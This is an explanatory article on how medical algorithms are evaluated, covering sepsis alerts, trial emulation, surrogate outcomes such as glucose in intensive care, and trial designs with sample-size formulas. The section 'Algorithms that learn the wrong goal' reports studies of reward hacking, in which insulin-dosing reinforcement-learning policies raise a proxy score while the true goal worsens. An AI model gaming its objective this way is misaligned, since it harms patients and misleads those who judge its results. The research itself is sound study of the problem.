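Records are a fairer test of a program that only predicts, because researchers can compare each prediction with what happened. But these programs often perform worse in new hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis. Its developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Independent researchers found an AUROC of only 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalisations (Lobentanzer, 2026, *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*). At a typical alert setting, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive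 Care Medicine*, a 2025 review.

Showing that a prediction helps patients is harder, and confounding is again a problem. Researchers followed TREWS, another sepsis alert system, which the same review praises, as it was used in more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But researchers did not randomise the response, so clinicians may have responded faster to clearer cases or on quieter wards, and those patients might have done better anyway.

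### Imitating a trial with records

In trial emulation, researchers analyze patient records according to the design of a trial. They first describe the trial they would run if they could, including who may join, which treatments it compares, when follow-up starts and which outcome it measures. They then find the patients in the records who would have qualified, group them by the treatment they received, and adjust for recorded differences between the groups.

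Using a fixed starting point for follow-up prevents a common error. Suppose researchers compare patients who received vasopressin during their first day with those who did not. A patient who dies in the second hour counts as untreated, even if the doctor had planned to start the drug in the third. Everyone in the vasopressin group lived long enough to receive it, so the drug looks protective even if it does nothing. An emulation avoids this by grouping patients by what their doctors did at the starting point, or by comparing strategies such as "start within six hours" while counting early deaths fairly.

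*Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* (Hruza, Sjölander and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to treatment rules by comparing the average outcome if everyone followed the rule with the average outcome under the care patients actually received. The second average comes straight from the records, so researchers have to estimate only the first. Hruza and colleagues also recommend comparing the rule with current guidelines, because a new rule may be better than past practice but no better than the guidelines.

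Researchers tested four estimators on simulated data. With 2,000 patients and correct statistical models, all four were accurate. With 200 patients and a rule that was no better than usual care, the two estimators that reweight patients were wrong by about 9 percentage points, and their 95% intervals contained the true value only about 30% of the time. When the researchers deliberately left an important variable out of the models, one estimator was wrong by 9 points even with 2,000 patients, and its intervals never contained the true value.

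Emulations can come close to real trials under good conditions. The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 randomised drug trials with US insurance claims and reported in 2023 that the emulated and real results had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely with the data, and 0.53 for the other 16. The project had picked trials that seemed possible to emulate, so a typical emulation would probably match its trial less well.

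Most of those trials also tested something simpler than an algorithm. They studied drugs that patients start at a clear moment, often comparing them with another drug that doctors prescribe to similar people. When a policy adjusts treatment every hour, doctors' unrecorded reasons for their choices can affect the comparison at every decision, and fewer patients will have received treatment that matched the policy throughout.

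## Does a better score mean a healthier patient?

The outcomes that matter most to patients, such as surviving or keeping their sight, are often rare or slow to appear. So whether researchers test an algorithm on virtual patients, on records or in a trial, they often measure a substitute, called a surrogate outcome. Time in range, average glucose and the amount of an antibiotic in the blood are all surrogates.

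Glucose is a useful surrogate only if the algorithm changes the dose, the dose changes glucose, and the change in glucose prevents complications or deaths. A simulator covers at most the first two steps. The UVA/Padova equations calculate glucose, insulin and glucagon, but not eye damage, infections or deaths. Researchers who report health outcomes from simulations usually calculate them from glucose, as Campos-Náñez and colleagues did for severe lows.

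The effect of a treatment on health has two parts:

effect on health = (change in the surrogate × health effect of each unit of change) + effects by other routes

Suppose an algorithm lowers average glucose in intensive care by 30 mg/dL, and each 10 mg/dL prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 patients, for a total of 6. But the extra insulin also causes severely low glucose in 60 more patients per 1,000, and one in six of them dies of it, which adds 10 deaths. So 4 more patients per 1,000 die, although the algorithm lowered average glucose as intended. A simulator could correctly predict the drop in average glucose and the number of severe lows, but not the deaths.

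A better score can also have no effect on health. Severe illness raises glucose through stress hormones, so patients with high glucose would die more often even if the glucose itself did no harm.

### Tight glucose control in intensive care

By 2001, doctors knew that critically ill patients with high glucose had more infections, organ failure and deaths, but according to Critical Care Reviews' *Leuven 1*, they lacked controlled trials to show whether lowering glucose would help. *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* (Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues, 2001) reported a trial that randomised 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium. One group received enough insulin to keep glucose at or below 110 mg/dL, and the other received insulin only when glucose rose above 215 mg/dL. Tight control reduced deaths in hospital by 34%, bloodstream infections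 by 46% and kidney failure requiring dialysis by 41%.

The whole chain seemed to hold here, although the trial couldn't show whether the lower glucose or the insulin itself had helped. Many professional organisations then recommended tight control. A second Leuven trial in 2006, with 1,200 medical patients, had less clear results. The American Thoracic Society's reading list *Intensive insulin therapy* describes less kidney injury and shorter stays with tight control, but no difference in deaths. Among patients who stayed at least three days, fewer died with tight control. That comparison is weak evidence, because nobody knows at the start how long a patient will stay, and the treatment itself may change the length of stay.

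*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, which randomised 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals. Staff aimed for a blood glucose of 81 to 108 mg/dL in the tight-control group and 180 or less in the other. The tight-control group received 50 units of insulin a day, against 17 in the other group, and its average glucose was 29 mg/dL lower. After 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other (odds ratio 1.14, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.28), or about one extra death for every 38 patients given tight control.

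Scoring the two treatments by how close they kept blood glucose to the range of 81 to 108 mg/dL would have favored the one that killed more people. A score based on the usual diabetes range of 70 to 180 mg/dL would have been less misleading, because the other group's average of 144 mg/dL was already within it.

Severe low blood glucose was an obvious possible explanation. In NICE-SUGAR, 6.8% of patients under tight control had glucose of 40 mg/dL or less, compared with 0.5% of the others. A later analysis found that patients who had these episodes died more often. The link was especially strong among patients who had received no insulin, where those with severe lows died at nearly four times the rate of patients without lows. Their illness probably caused the lows, so low glucose is partly a sign of how ill someone is.

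Differences in feeding may also explain why the trials disagreed. In the Leuven trials, patients received nutrition through a vein from early on, which puts a lot of glucose directly into the blood. In NICE-SUGAR, about 70% of calories went through the gut. Poor glucose control is a third possible explanation. According to *Improving glycemic control in critically ill patients*, patients in the trials that failed to confirm the benefit spent less time at their target, and trials with better algorithms might still show that tight control works.

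### An algorithm that hit its target

The Leuven group had such an algorithm, LOGIC-Insulin, which grew out of an intensive-care version of Bergman's minimal model, the same small set of equations that describes patients A and B. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* reports a randomised trial of 1,550 patients. The median penalty score for straying from the target range was 10.8 with the software and 17.1 with trained nurses.

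Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, then used the software in the TGC-fast trial to test whether patients benefit. They randomised 9,230 patients, none of whom received early feeding through a vein, which hospitals had largely stopped by then. In one group, the software aimed to keep blood glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL. The other group received insulin only when glucose rose above 215 mg/dL.

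| Trial | Glucose in mg/dL: tight, looser | Severe lows: tight, looser | Deaths: tight, looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2001 | 103, 153 | 5.1%, 0.8% | 7.2%, 10.9% |
| NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | 115, 144 | 6.8%, 0.5% | 27.5%, 24.9% |
| TGC-fast, 2023 | 107, 140 | 1.0%, 0.7% | 10.5%, 10.1% |

The glucose figures for Leuven and TGC-fast are morning values, while those for NICE-SUGAR are averages over the whole stay. The death figures for Leuven cover deaths in hospital, while those for the other two trials cover deaths within 90 days.

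In TGC-fast, the software kept blood glucose within a tight range and avoided almost all of the extra episodes of severe low blood glucose, but patients did not leave intensive care any sooner. The hazard ratio for leaving alive was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.04). The difference in deaths was consistent with chance (p = 0.51). Severe kidney injury appeared somewhat less common with tight control, but this was a secondary outcome.

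Comparing results across trials is less reliable than comparing groups within one trial, because the patients differed as well as the treatments. Still, TGC-fast makes it plausible that low blood glucose caused much of the harm in NICE-SUGAR, and it shows that avoiding low glucose was not enough to produce a benefit. Lowering glucose from about 140 to 107 mg/dL seems to do little for patients who are not receiving early intravenous feeding. The trial doesn't show whether a glucose of 200 is safe. Its protocol, *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, allowed levels up to 215 in the group with the looser target, but that group's median was 140 and few of its patients stayed as high as 200.

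Even in patients fed early through a vein, tight blood glucose control did not reduce every complication. *Impact of tight blood glucose control on atrial fibrillation* pools two large trials in such patients. About a third of them developed this irregular heartbeat, and tight control did not change that proportion, except possibly in people with diabetes.

### Where lower glucose did protect people

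In type 1 diabetes, there is much stronger evidence that lowering glucose improves health. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial followed 1,441 people for an average of 6.5 years. HbA1c was about 7% with intensive treatment and 9% with the usual treatment of the time. Among people who had no eye damage at the start, intensive treatment cut the risk of developing it by 76%. Kidney and nerve damage were also less common with intensive treatment.

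Researchers kept following the participants after the trial. HbA1c in the two groups soon converged at around 8%, but the difference in health remained. About 17 years after the trial began, the intensive-treatment group had suffered 42% fewer heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events. After 27 years, 43 of its 711 members had died, compared with 64 of 730 in the other group. Intensive treatment had made severe low blood sugar about three times as common during the trial, but the benefit outweighed this harm.

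Duration is probably one reason the results differ from those in intensive care. In NICE-SUGAR, the typical patient received the study treatment for just over four days, whereas diabetes damages small blood vessels over years.

This evidence supports time in range less directly, because the trial took place before continuous glucose monitors existed. Researchers later estimated time in range from seven finger-prick readings that participants took on one day every three months. The rate of worsening eye disease was 64% higher for each 10 percentage points less time in range. But time in range and HbA1c rise and fall together, so this doesn't show that one is a better measure than the other.

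The trial also tested a much larger change than most algorithms achieve. By rule of thumb, its 2-point difference in HbA1c corresponds to about 40 percentage points of time in range, or nearly ten hours a day. An algorithm that adds 5 points can't be expected to prevent anywhere near three-quarters of new eye disease.

### Antibiotics and ventilators

A surrogate can also mislead when the algorithm barely changes it. Beta-lactam antibiotics, such as penicillin, work best if the free drug in the blood stays above the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria from growing. *Standard versus double dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics in critically ill patients* gives the usual target as staying above that concentration 100% of the time. Critically ill patients clear drugs at very different rates. *The effect of therapeutic drug monitoring of beta-lactam and fluoroquinolones*, the protocol of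 the Dutch DOLPHIN trial, reports that at most 60% of them reach the target for beta-lactams and only 30% for fluoroquinolones, another antibiotic family.

*Model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients* (Ewoldt, Abdulla and colleagues, 2023) describes DOLPHIN, a trial in eight Dutch hospitals with time in intensive care as its main outcome. Staff measured the drug in the blood, and software used the measurement and a model of how patients clear the drug to recommend a new dose. Of the 388 patients, 189 received software-guided doses and 199 received standard ones. The median stay was 10 days with the software and 8 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

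On day 3, 59.5% of the software group had reached the target, compared with 60.4% of the standard group. Because these rates were so similar, the trial provides little evidence about whether reaching the target helps patients.

Delays in adjusting the dose may explain why. According to *Exploring the Impact of Model-Informed Precision Dosing on Procalcitonin Concentrations*, patients joined up to 36 hours after their first dose, staff took the first measurement up to 36 hours after that, and the dosing recommendation came within another 12 hours. A patient could therefore wait three and a half days for the first adjusted dose. A simulation that applied the new dose on the first day would have left out this delay.

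The link from drug levels to recovery is also uncertain. *Beta-Lactam Dose Optimisation in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review, notes that patients who miss the target don't always do worse. *Assessment of the practical impact of adjusting beta-lactam dosages* describes another trial of real-time dose calculations, which also found no significant benefit in 252 patients. BULLSEYE, a Dutch trial, compares standard with double doses in patients with sepsis. Doubling the dose should raise drug levels in nearly everyone, which would test more directly whether higher levels improve recovery.

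Ventilator settings that raise blood oxygen, a surrogate measure, can also increase the risk of death. In 2000, a US trial of 861 patients with severe lung injury compared large and small breaths from ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients. Large breaths put more oxygen into the blood during the first days, but 39.8% of the patients who received them died, compared with 31.0% of those who received small breaths. The large breaths probably overstretched the lungs. An algorithm that maximised early blood oxygen would have chosen the more dangerous setting.

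*Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation*, the protocol for the ACTiVE trial, describes a plan to randomise 1,200 patients to a fully automated ventilator mode or to ordinary settings. The main outcome is the number of days in the first 28 that a patient is alive and off the ventilator. Researchers will also score the quality of breathing, breath by breath, over 24 hours. With both measurements, they can tell a system that fails to improve breathing from one that improves it without helping patients recover.

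### Algorithms that learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning makes the choice of score more important, because the algorithm searches for the policy that scores highest. AI researchers call the score a proxy reward and the goal behind it the true reward. They call it reward hacking when a policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained neural networks of different sizes to dose insulin in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward was a standard measure of glucose risk. They used the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, to represent a patient with little money. This was the cost of insulin, at $0.32 a unit, plus the expected cost of emergency visits for low glucose, at $1,350 each.

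Larger networks protected virtual patients from low blood sugar better than smaller ones did, but they gave more insulin, and the total cost went up. At these prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. For someone who uses 42 units a day, 10% more insulin would cost about $1.34 a day, so it would have to prevent one visit roughly every thousand days to pay for itself.

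Most doctors would say the networks did the right thing. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose goal the researchers treat as the true one. Still, the experiment shows that a better optimiser can widen the gap between a score and a goal that the score leaves out. Pan and colleagues tried nine such pairs of rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic and a pandemic. For five of the pairs, the true reward fell as the networks became more capable.

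In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied glucose control using a proxy reward that prioritised saving money on insulin and a true reward that measured the patient's health risk. They started with a policy that copied a conventional controller. Under that policy, the two rewards rose and fell together, so the proxy looked reasonable. They then trained the policy to maximise the proxy.

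| Policy | Health score, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Copy of the conventional controller | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses and glucose levels | −47.6 |
| Trained on the health score itself | −43.4 |

The policy trained on the proxy alone had a health score about eight times worse than the controller it started from. Penalizing doses that differed from the original controller's prevented this decline but brought no improvement. Giving slightly less insulin every five minutes changes each dose very little, but over time it can take glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also took glucose levels into account worked much better.

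Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much can go wrong:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the original policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. D measures how unfamiliar the new policy's situations are. It is the ratio of each situation's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the original one, averaged over the new policy's situations, minus 1.

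Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 0.5 standard deviations. If D is 0.25, the true reward must improve by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If D is 1, that lower bound falls to −0.125, so the formula can no longer rule out harm. A high correlation measured in ordinary care therefore protects patients only while the algorithm keeps them in roughly those conditions.

The experiment shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training so that the unrestrained policy would exploit the proxy. They also chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. Their true reward is itself a formula applied to simulated glucose, so a policy with a perfect score could still fail to help patients, as tight control did in TGC-fast.

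### How long to wait for outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI neglects the outcomes of treatment. They compare it with medicine before the 1990s, when critics complained that trials concentrated on surrogates, such as substances in the blood, instead of outcomes such as deaths from heart disease. From a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, they examined the 789 that concerned treatment. In 702 of these, the "correct" answers came from guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 of the 789 were reusable tests of treatment based on what had happened to real patients.

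Agreement with experts is also a surrogate, and it can be a loose one. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health chatbots, uses the model GPT-4.1 to grade answers. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was factually accurate. All three agreed in 66.2%. Even if every unanimous verdict was right, GPT-4.1's accuracy as a grader could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, because there are only opinions to judge the other cases by.

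They also describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. One of her drugs was causing the swelling, and a second drug, given to treat the swelling, was lowering her potassium. Her doctor replaced the first and reduced the second, and she improved. OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool that cites guidelines, suggested increasing the second. A test that rewards following guidelines might score the tool's plan higher, even though she improved on the doctor's. A single case can't show how often this happens.

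Their remedy is to train medical AI on long-term patient records and evaluate it mainly on whether it can predict the results of completed randomised trials. Training on records would bring back the problem of doctors' unrecorded reasons for their decisions. Predicting trial results is a better check, but a good score would not prove that a model has learned what treatments do, as Koyun's registry model showed.

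Kaul and Khurshid want developers to estimate, at least roughly, how much a better prediction improves patients' health, but they don't ask anyone to hold back a tool until its effect on deaths has been tested in a trial. One objection is that focusing on outcomes undervalues tools that help at earlier steps in care, such as reading scans or writing notes. They reply that medicine's turn towards outcomes in the 1990s did not stop laboratory research, and they expect the shift they propose to take years.

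A stricter rule would require much larger and longer trials. A trial needs about 9,100 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 25% to 22.5%. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point gain in time in range, it needs about 280, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points. The diabetes trial took 6.5 years, and a company may replace its insulin software several times in that period. If regulators had required evidence of fewer complications before approving automated insulin delivery, many people would have spent those years with worse glucose control and more work managing their diabetes.

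The argument that better glucose control means better health is strong for type 1 diabetes, because a long randomised trial has already tested the link between glucose and complications. Glucose trials there still have to count severe lows and other harms in real people. The argument is much weaker in intensive care. LOGIC-Insulin's tight control would have looked better in a trial that measured only glucose, but a trial of 9,230 patients found that it did not get them home sooner or save more lives.

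## Which trial designs show whether an algorithm helps patients?

Large randomised trials that measure the outcomes patients care about give the strongest evidence, but developers usually start by running the algorithm where it can't affect anyone. A few closely monitored people then use it, and researchers then compare it with another treatment in larger groups. Most algorithms stop early in this process. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness.

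### Silent running

In a silent trial, the algorithm receives live data in the hospital or clinic that might use it, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long a child will stay. The model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions to the heart services from January to June 2024, and the team compared these predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

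A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the algorithm's predictions, is a good test of accuracy for a program that only predicts. The patients arrive after training has finished, and no clinician can change the result by acting on a prediction. A silent trial also exposes practical faults, such as slow responses and incompatible data. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it can't establish whether a tool saves staff time.

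Silent running reveals less about an algorithm that chooses treatment. Suppose a person takes 3 units of insulin with lunch and the silent algorithm would have given 6. Researchers can check the algorithm's forecast for 3 units and ask a specialist whether 6 would have been reasonable, but they can't observe what 6 units would have done, as with past records. Silent running also doesn't test how the algorithm responds to the effects of its own doses, which is most of the difficulty in controlling glucose.

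Research teams run silent trials in widely varying ways. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some of the trials covered by *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* measured accuracy in ways that were no use to clinicians, and no formal guidelines exist. An international project called CANAIRI is drafting some. In *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), project members identify a lack of local evidence as a major gap, since a tool that works in one hospital may fail in the next. McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to become mandatory. That seems reasonable because they carry little risk, provided nobody treats passing one as evidence of benefit to patients.

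### A few people, closely watched

The next step is to let the algorithm treat a few people under supervision. *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, listed on CenterWatch, is a University of Virginia study of 16 adults with type 1 diabetes. It adds a dosing module trained by reinforcement learning to an existing closed-loop algorithm. Participants use the existing algorithm at home for a week, spend three days in a hotel session, then use the new version at home for another week. Each needs a companion nearby who knows how to handle severe low blood sugar.

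A study like this can catch a crash, a lost pump connection or gross overdosing. It says very little about rare harm. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, the highest rate that is still plausible, at the 95% level, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for larger groups

Even if none of 16 people has a severe low, the true risk could be as high as 17% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). The study also excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year, which left out the people most at risk. The registry calls it a randomised crossover, but everyone has their home weeks in the same order, so a difference between those weeks could reflect practice with the system.

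### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators sometimes let an algorithm treat the public before anyone has compared it with ordinary care. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments for adults without a doctor's visit. It uses photographs of the patient's face and answers to health questions, and it can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

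ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician checks its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample once a week.

This is a sensible way to look for dangerous prescriptions. The 600 reviews would almost certainly include an error that a physician would recognise if 1% of prescriptions contained one, but more often than not they would include none if the rate were 1 in 1,000.

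The pilot's stages don't measure benefit because they have no comparison group. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether anyone's skin improved as a result. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company sends the state monthly reports with the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. Some patients who improve would have done so anyway.

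The company's main argument for the system is access, since it hopes to reach people who would otherwise wait a long time for care or go without it. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people who sign up to either the AI system or the ordinary route, in which some may never get an appointment. After 12 weeks, a dermatologist who didn't know which group each person was in could score photographs from both groups.

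An earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, had the same limitation in its first months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence on benefits, because the office scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months, but the sample was small.

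### How many people a trial needs

The simplest trial that does measure benefit has parallel groups. Chance assigns each person to the algorithm or the comparator, and everyone stays in one group to the end. The number of people it needs depends on how much the outcome varies between people and how large a benefit the researchers expect:

people per group = 2σ²(1.96 + 1.28)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the true benefit. The 1.96 comes from testing at the two-sided 5% level, and the 1.28 comes from requiring 90% power, a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if the benefit is δ.

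Suppose time in range has a standard deviation of 12 points and the simulated benefit is 10 points. The formula gives 2 × 144 × 10.5 / 100, or 31 people per group. If the true benefit is 5 points, δ is halved and the trial needs about four times as many people, or 122 per group. The table shows how the 62-person trial planned around the simulation would perform at various true benefits.

| True benefit | Power with 31 per group | People per group for 90% power |
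|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 91% | 31 |
| 7 points | 63% | 62 |
| 5 points | 37% | 122 |
| 3 points | 16% | 337 |

If the true benefit were 5 points, or 72 minutes a day, the small trial would probably miss it, and readers might conclude that the algorithm doesn't work. Any statistically significant result in the algorithm's favour would overstate the true benefit, because with 31 people per group a difference has to reach about 6 points to be significant.

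A simulator can also get σ wrong. In the study by Resalat and colleagues, time in range varied less among the virtual patients than among the matching real ones. Because the required sample size is proportional to σ squared, a trial planned with the simulated σ would have only 40% of the people it needed. It is safer to take σ from real patients and set δ at the smallest benefit that would justify using the algorithm.

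### Using each person twice

In a randomised crossover, each person uses both treatments, in random order, and the researchers compare the two periods within each person. This removes the differences between people, which are usually the largest source of variation. The formula becomes:

people in total = σ_d²(1.96 + 1.28)² / δ²

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the within-person differences. If it is 8 points, a trial needs about 27 people to detect a 5-point benefit, compared with 244 in two parallel groups. (A more exact calculation adds one or two people.) The saving depends on how strongly each person's results in the two periods are correlated. A σ_d of 8 implies a correlation of 0.78. With a correlation of 0.3, the trial would need 85 people.

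The random order matters because glucose control may change over the months for reasons unrelated to the treatment, such as the season or practice with the pump. If half of the participants start with each treatment, these changes affect both treatments equally and cancel out.

The main threat to a crossover is carry-over, when the effect of one treatment lasts into the next period. Someone may leave the algorithm period with better pump settings, or having learned which breakfasts cause trouble. If κ is the part of the benefit that lingers in the comparator period, then:

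measured benefit = δ − κ/2

In a crossover trial, carry-over from the algorithm lowers the measured benefit by half its size, because only the people who had the algorithm first bring any of it into their comparator period. With a true benefit of 5 points and a carry-over of 2, the trial would measure 4. To reduce carry-over, researchers can leave a gap between the periods, called a washout, or ignore the first weeks of each period. A washout works well for insulin, which leaves the body within hours, but it doesn't remove what people have learned. A statistical test for carry-over in a trial of 27 people would usually miss that effect.

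Parallel-group trials avoid carryover because each patient gets only one treatment. They are the only choice when an outcome can't be undone, as with death or lasting eye damage. They also suit algorithms that take months to adapt, since a crossover trial would have to last twice as long.

### When "no worse" is enough

Some algorithms are worth having even if they don't improve glucose. Many people would welcome a fully closed loop that needs no meal entries, even if their time in range stayed the same. A non-inferiority trial is designed to rule out that such an algorithm is worse than its comparator by more than a margin M. It is like a one-sided equivalence test, since the algorithm may be better by any amount. The trial shows non-inferiority if the confidence interval for the difference in time in range (algorithm minus comparator) lies entirely above −M.

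If the two treatments are truly equal, the sample size formula still applies, with the margin M in place of δ. A margin of 5 points requires 122 people per group, and a margin of 3 requires 337. The generous 8-point margin used in the simulated comparison of glargine and degludec would require 48.

When people in a trial don't use their assigned treatment, the groups become more alike. In an ordinary trial, this makes a real benefit harder to find, but in a non-inferiority trial it can make a worse treatment look acceptable. Repeated non-inferiority trials can also let software get worse with each update. If each new version is 2 points worse than the last and passes with a margin of 3, the fifth update will be 10 points worse than the original. Testing each version against a fixed reference avoids this.

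### Algorithm alone, or algorithm and clinician

An insulin pump carries out its algorithm's decisions, but most hospital algorithms only advise. Investigators have to specify in advance which effect, called the estimand, a trial will estimate. For the algorithm alone, the estimand is the average outcome if staff carried out every recommendation, minus the average under the comparator. For the algorithm plus clinician, it is the average outcome when clinicians see the advice and decide whether to follow it, minus the average when they don't see it. These two effects can differ greatly, as they did for the chatbots that performed much better alone than with real users.

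The effect of advice can also change as clinicians get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance, more than half of them medical, and finds that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure in any way. It defines four effects, which the invented figures below illustrate. The outcome in these figures is the percentage of patients whose clinicians give them the right dose at a later point in a trial.

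| What the clinicians have seen | Right dose |
|---|---|
| Never any advice | 70% |
| Advice for the first time, on this patient | 78% |
| Advice on every patient so far | 74% |
| Advice on every patient until now, then none | 66% |

The immediate effect is 78 − 70, or 8 points. The habituation effect is 74 − 78, or −4 points, perhaps because clinicians have begun to ignore alerts or accept bad ones. The global effect compares always having advice with never having it. It is 74 − 70, or 4 points, and always equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The skilling effect is 66 − 70, or −4 points. These clinicians have become worse at dosing without help, which will matter when the system goes down.

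A hospital deciding whether to install the system needs to know the global effect. A short trial would measure something closer to the immediate effect and show twice the benefit. A trial in which clinicians cross over would also overstate the benefit. Clinicians who lost the algorithm halfway through would score 66% in their comparator period instead of 70%, so κ is −4 and the trial would measure a benefit of 6 points.

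Randomising each patient separately, so that a clinician sees advice for some patients and not others, has a related flaw. Suppose advice improves an outcome by 10 points for a clinician who has never seen any, and alert fatigue reduces this by 8 points times the share of earlier patients with advice. A trial that shows advice for a random half of patients will measure a benefit of about 6 points (10 − 8 × 0.5). Once the hospital shows advice for every patient, the benefit will be 2 points. If clinicians instead learn over time when to trust the algorithm, the trial will understate the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi derive such biases for alert fatigue, growing over-reliance and improving judgement. They also note that randomising each patient gives more precise estimates, which may outweigh the bias in a small trial.

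Their own proposal, the stepped double wedge, randomises clinicians to different schedules. Some always see advice, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at staggered times. With five periods there are ten schedules, and researchers can estimate all four effects by comparing the right groups in the same period. However, the design is less efficient. If 20 clinicians are split evenly across the ten schedules, only four of them still contribute to the estimate of the global effect in the last period.

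The method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and that clinicians don't influence one another. The second assumption is doubtful on a hospital ward, where clinicians talk to each other.

### Randomising clinics instead of patients

When clinicians or patients in the comparator group pick up the algorithm's habits, the trial is contaminated. If a share c of the comparator group in effect receives the algorithm, then:

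measured benefit = (1 − c) × δ

With c at 30%, a true benefit of 5 points is measured as 3.5 points, and the trial needs 248 people per group instead of 122. Even with the larger groups, the trial will underestimate the benefit.

A cluster trial prevents much of this by assigning whole clinics, wards or hospitals to one treatment. But patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so each extra patient there adds less information. The sample size has to grow by a factor of:

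1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per clinic, and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clinics. With 20 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The trial then needs 238 people, or 12 clinics, per group. Contamination of 30% would have required about the same sample size and would also have biased the result.

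Recruiting more patients at each clinic soon stops helping. With 50 per clinic the factor is 3.45, and this trial needs at least seven clinics per group however many patients each clinic enrols. A trial that randomises two large hospitals, one to each treatment, can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of other differences between the hospitals, even with 10,000 patients.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts with ordinary care and switches to the algorithm at a randomly assigned time. This design suits a hospital group that plans to install the system everywhere anyway but can't train all its staff at once. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs for AI, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recommend it for such cases and say it effectively rules out bias from time trends.

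The analysis has to earn that protection. Take four clinics followed for five months, with one switching at the start of each month from the second. The clinic-months with ordinary care fall on average in month 2, and those with the algorithm in month 4. If glucose control is improving by 1 point a month everywhere, because of better sensors, say, a simple comparison will credit a useless algorithm with 2 points. The usual remedy is to fit a model in which:

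outcome = the clinic's own level + the month's level + θ × (1 if using the algorithm, 0 if not) + chance

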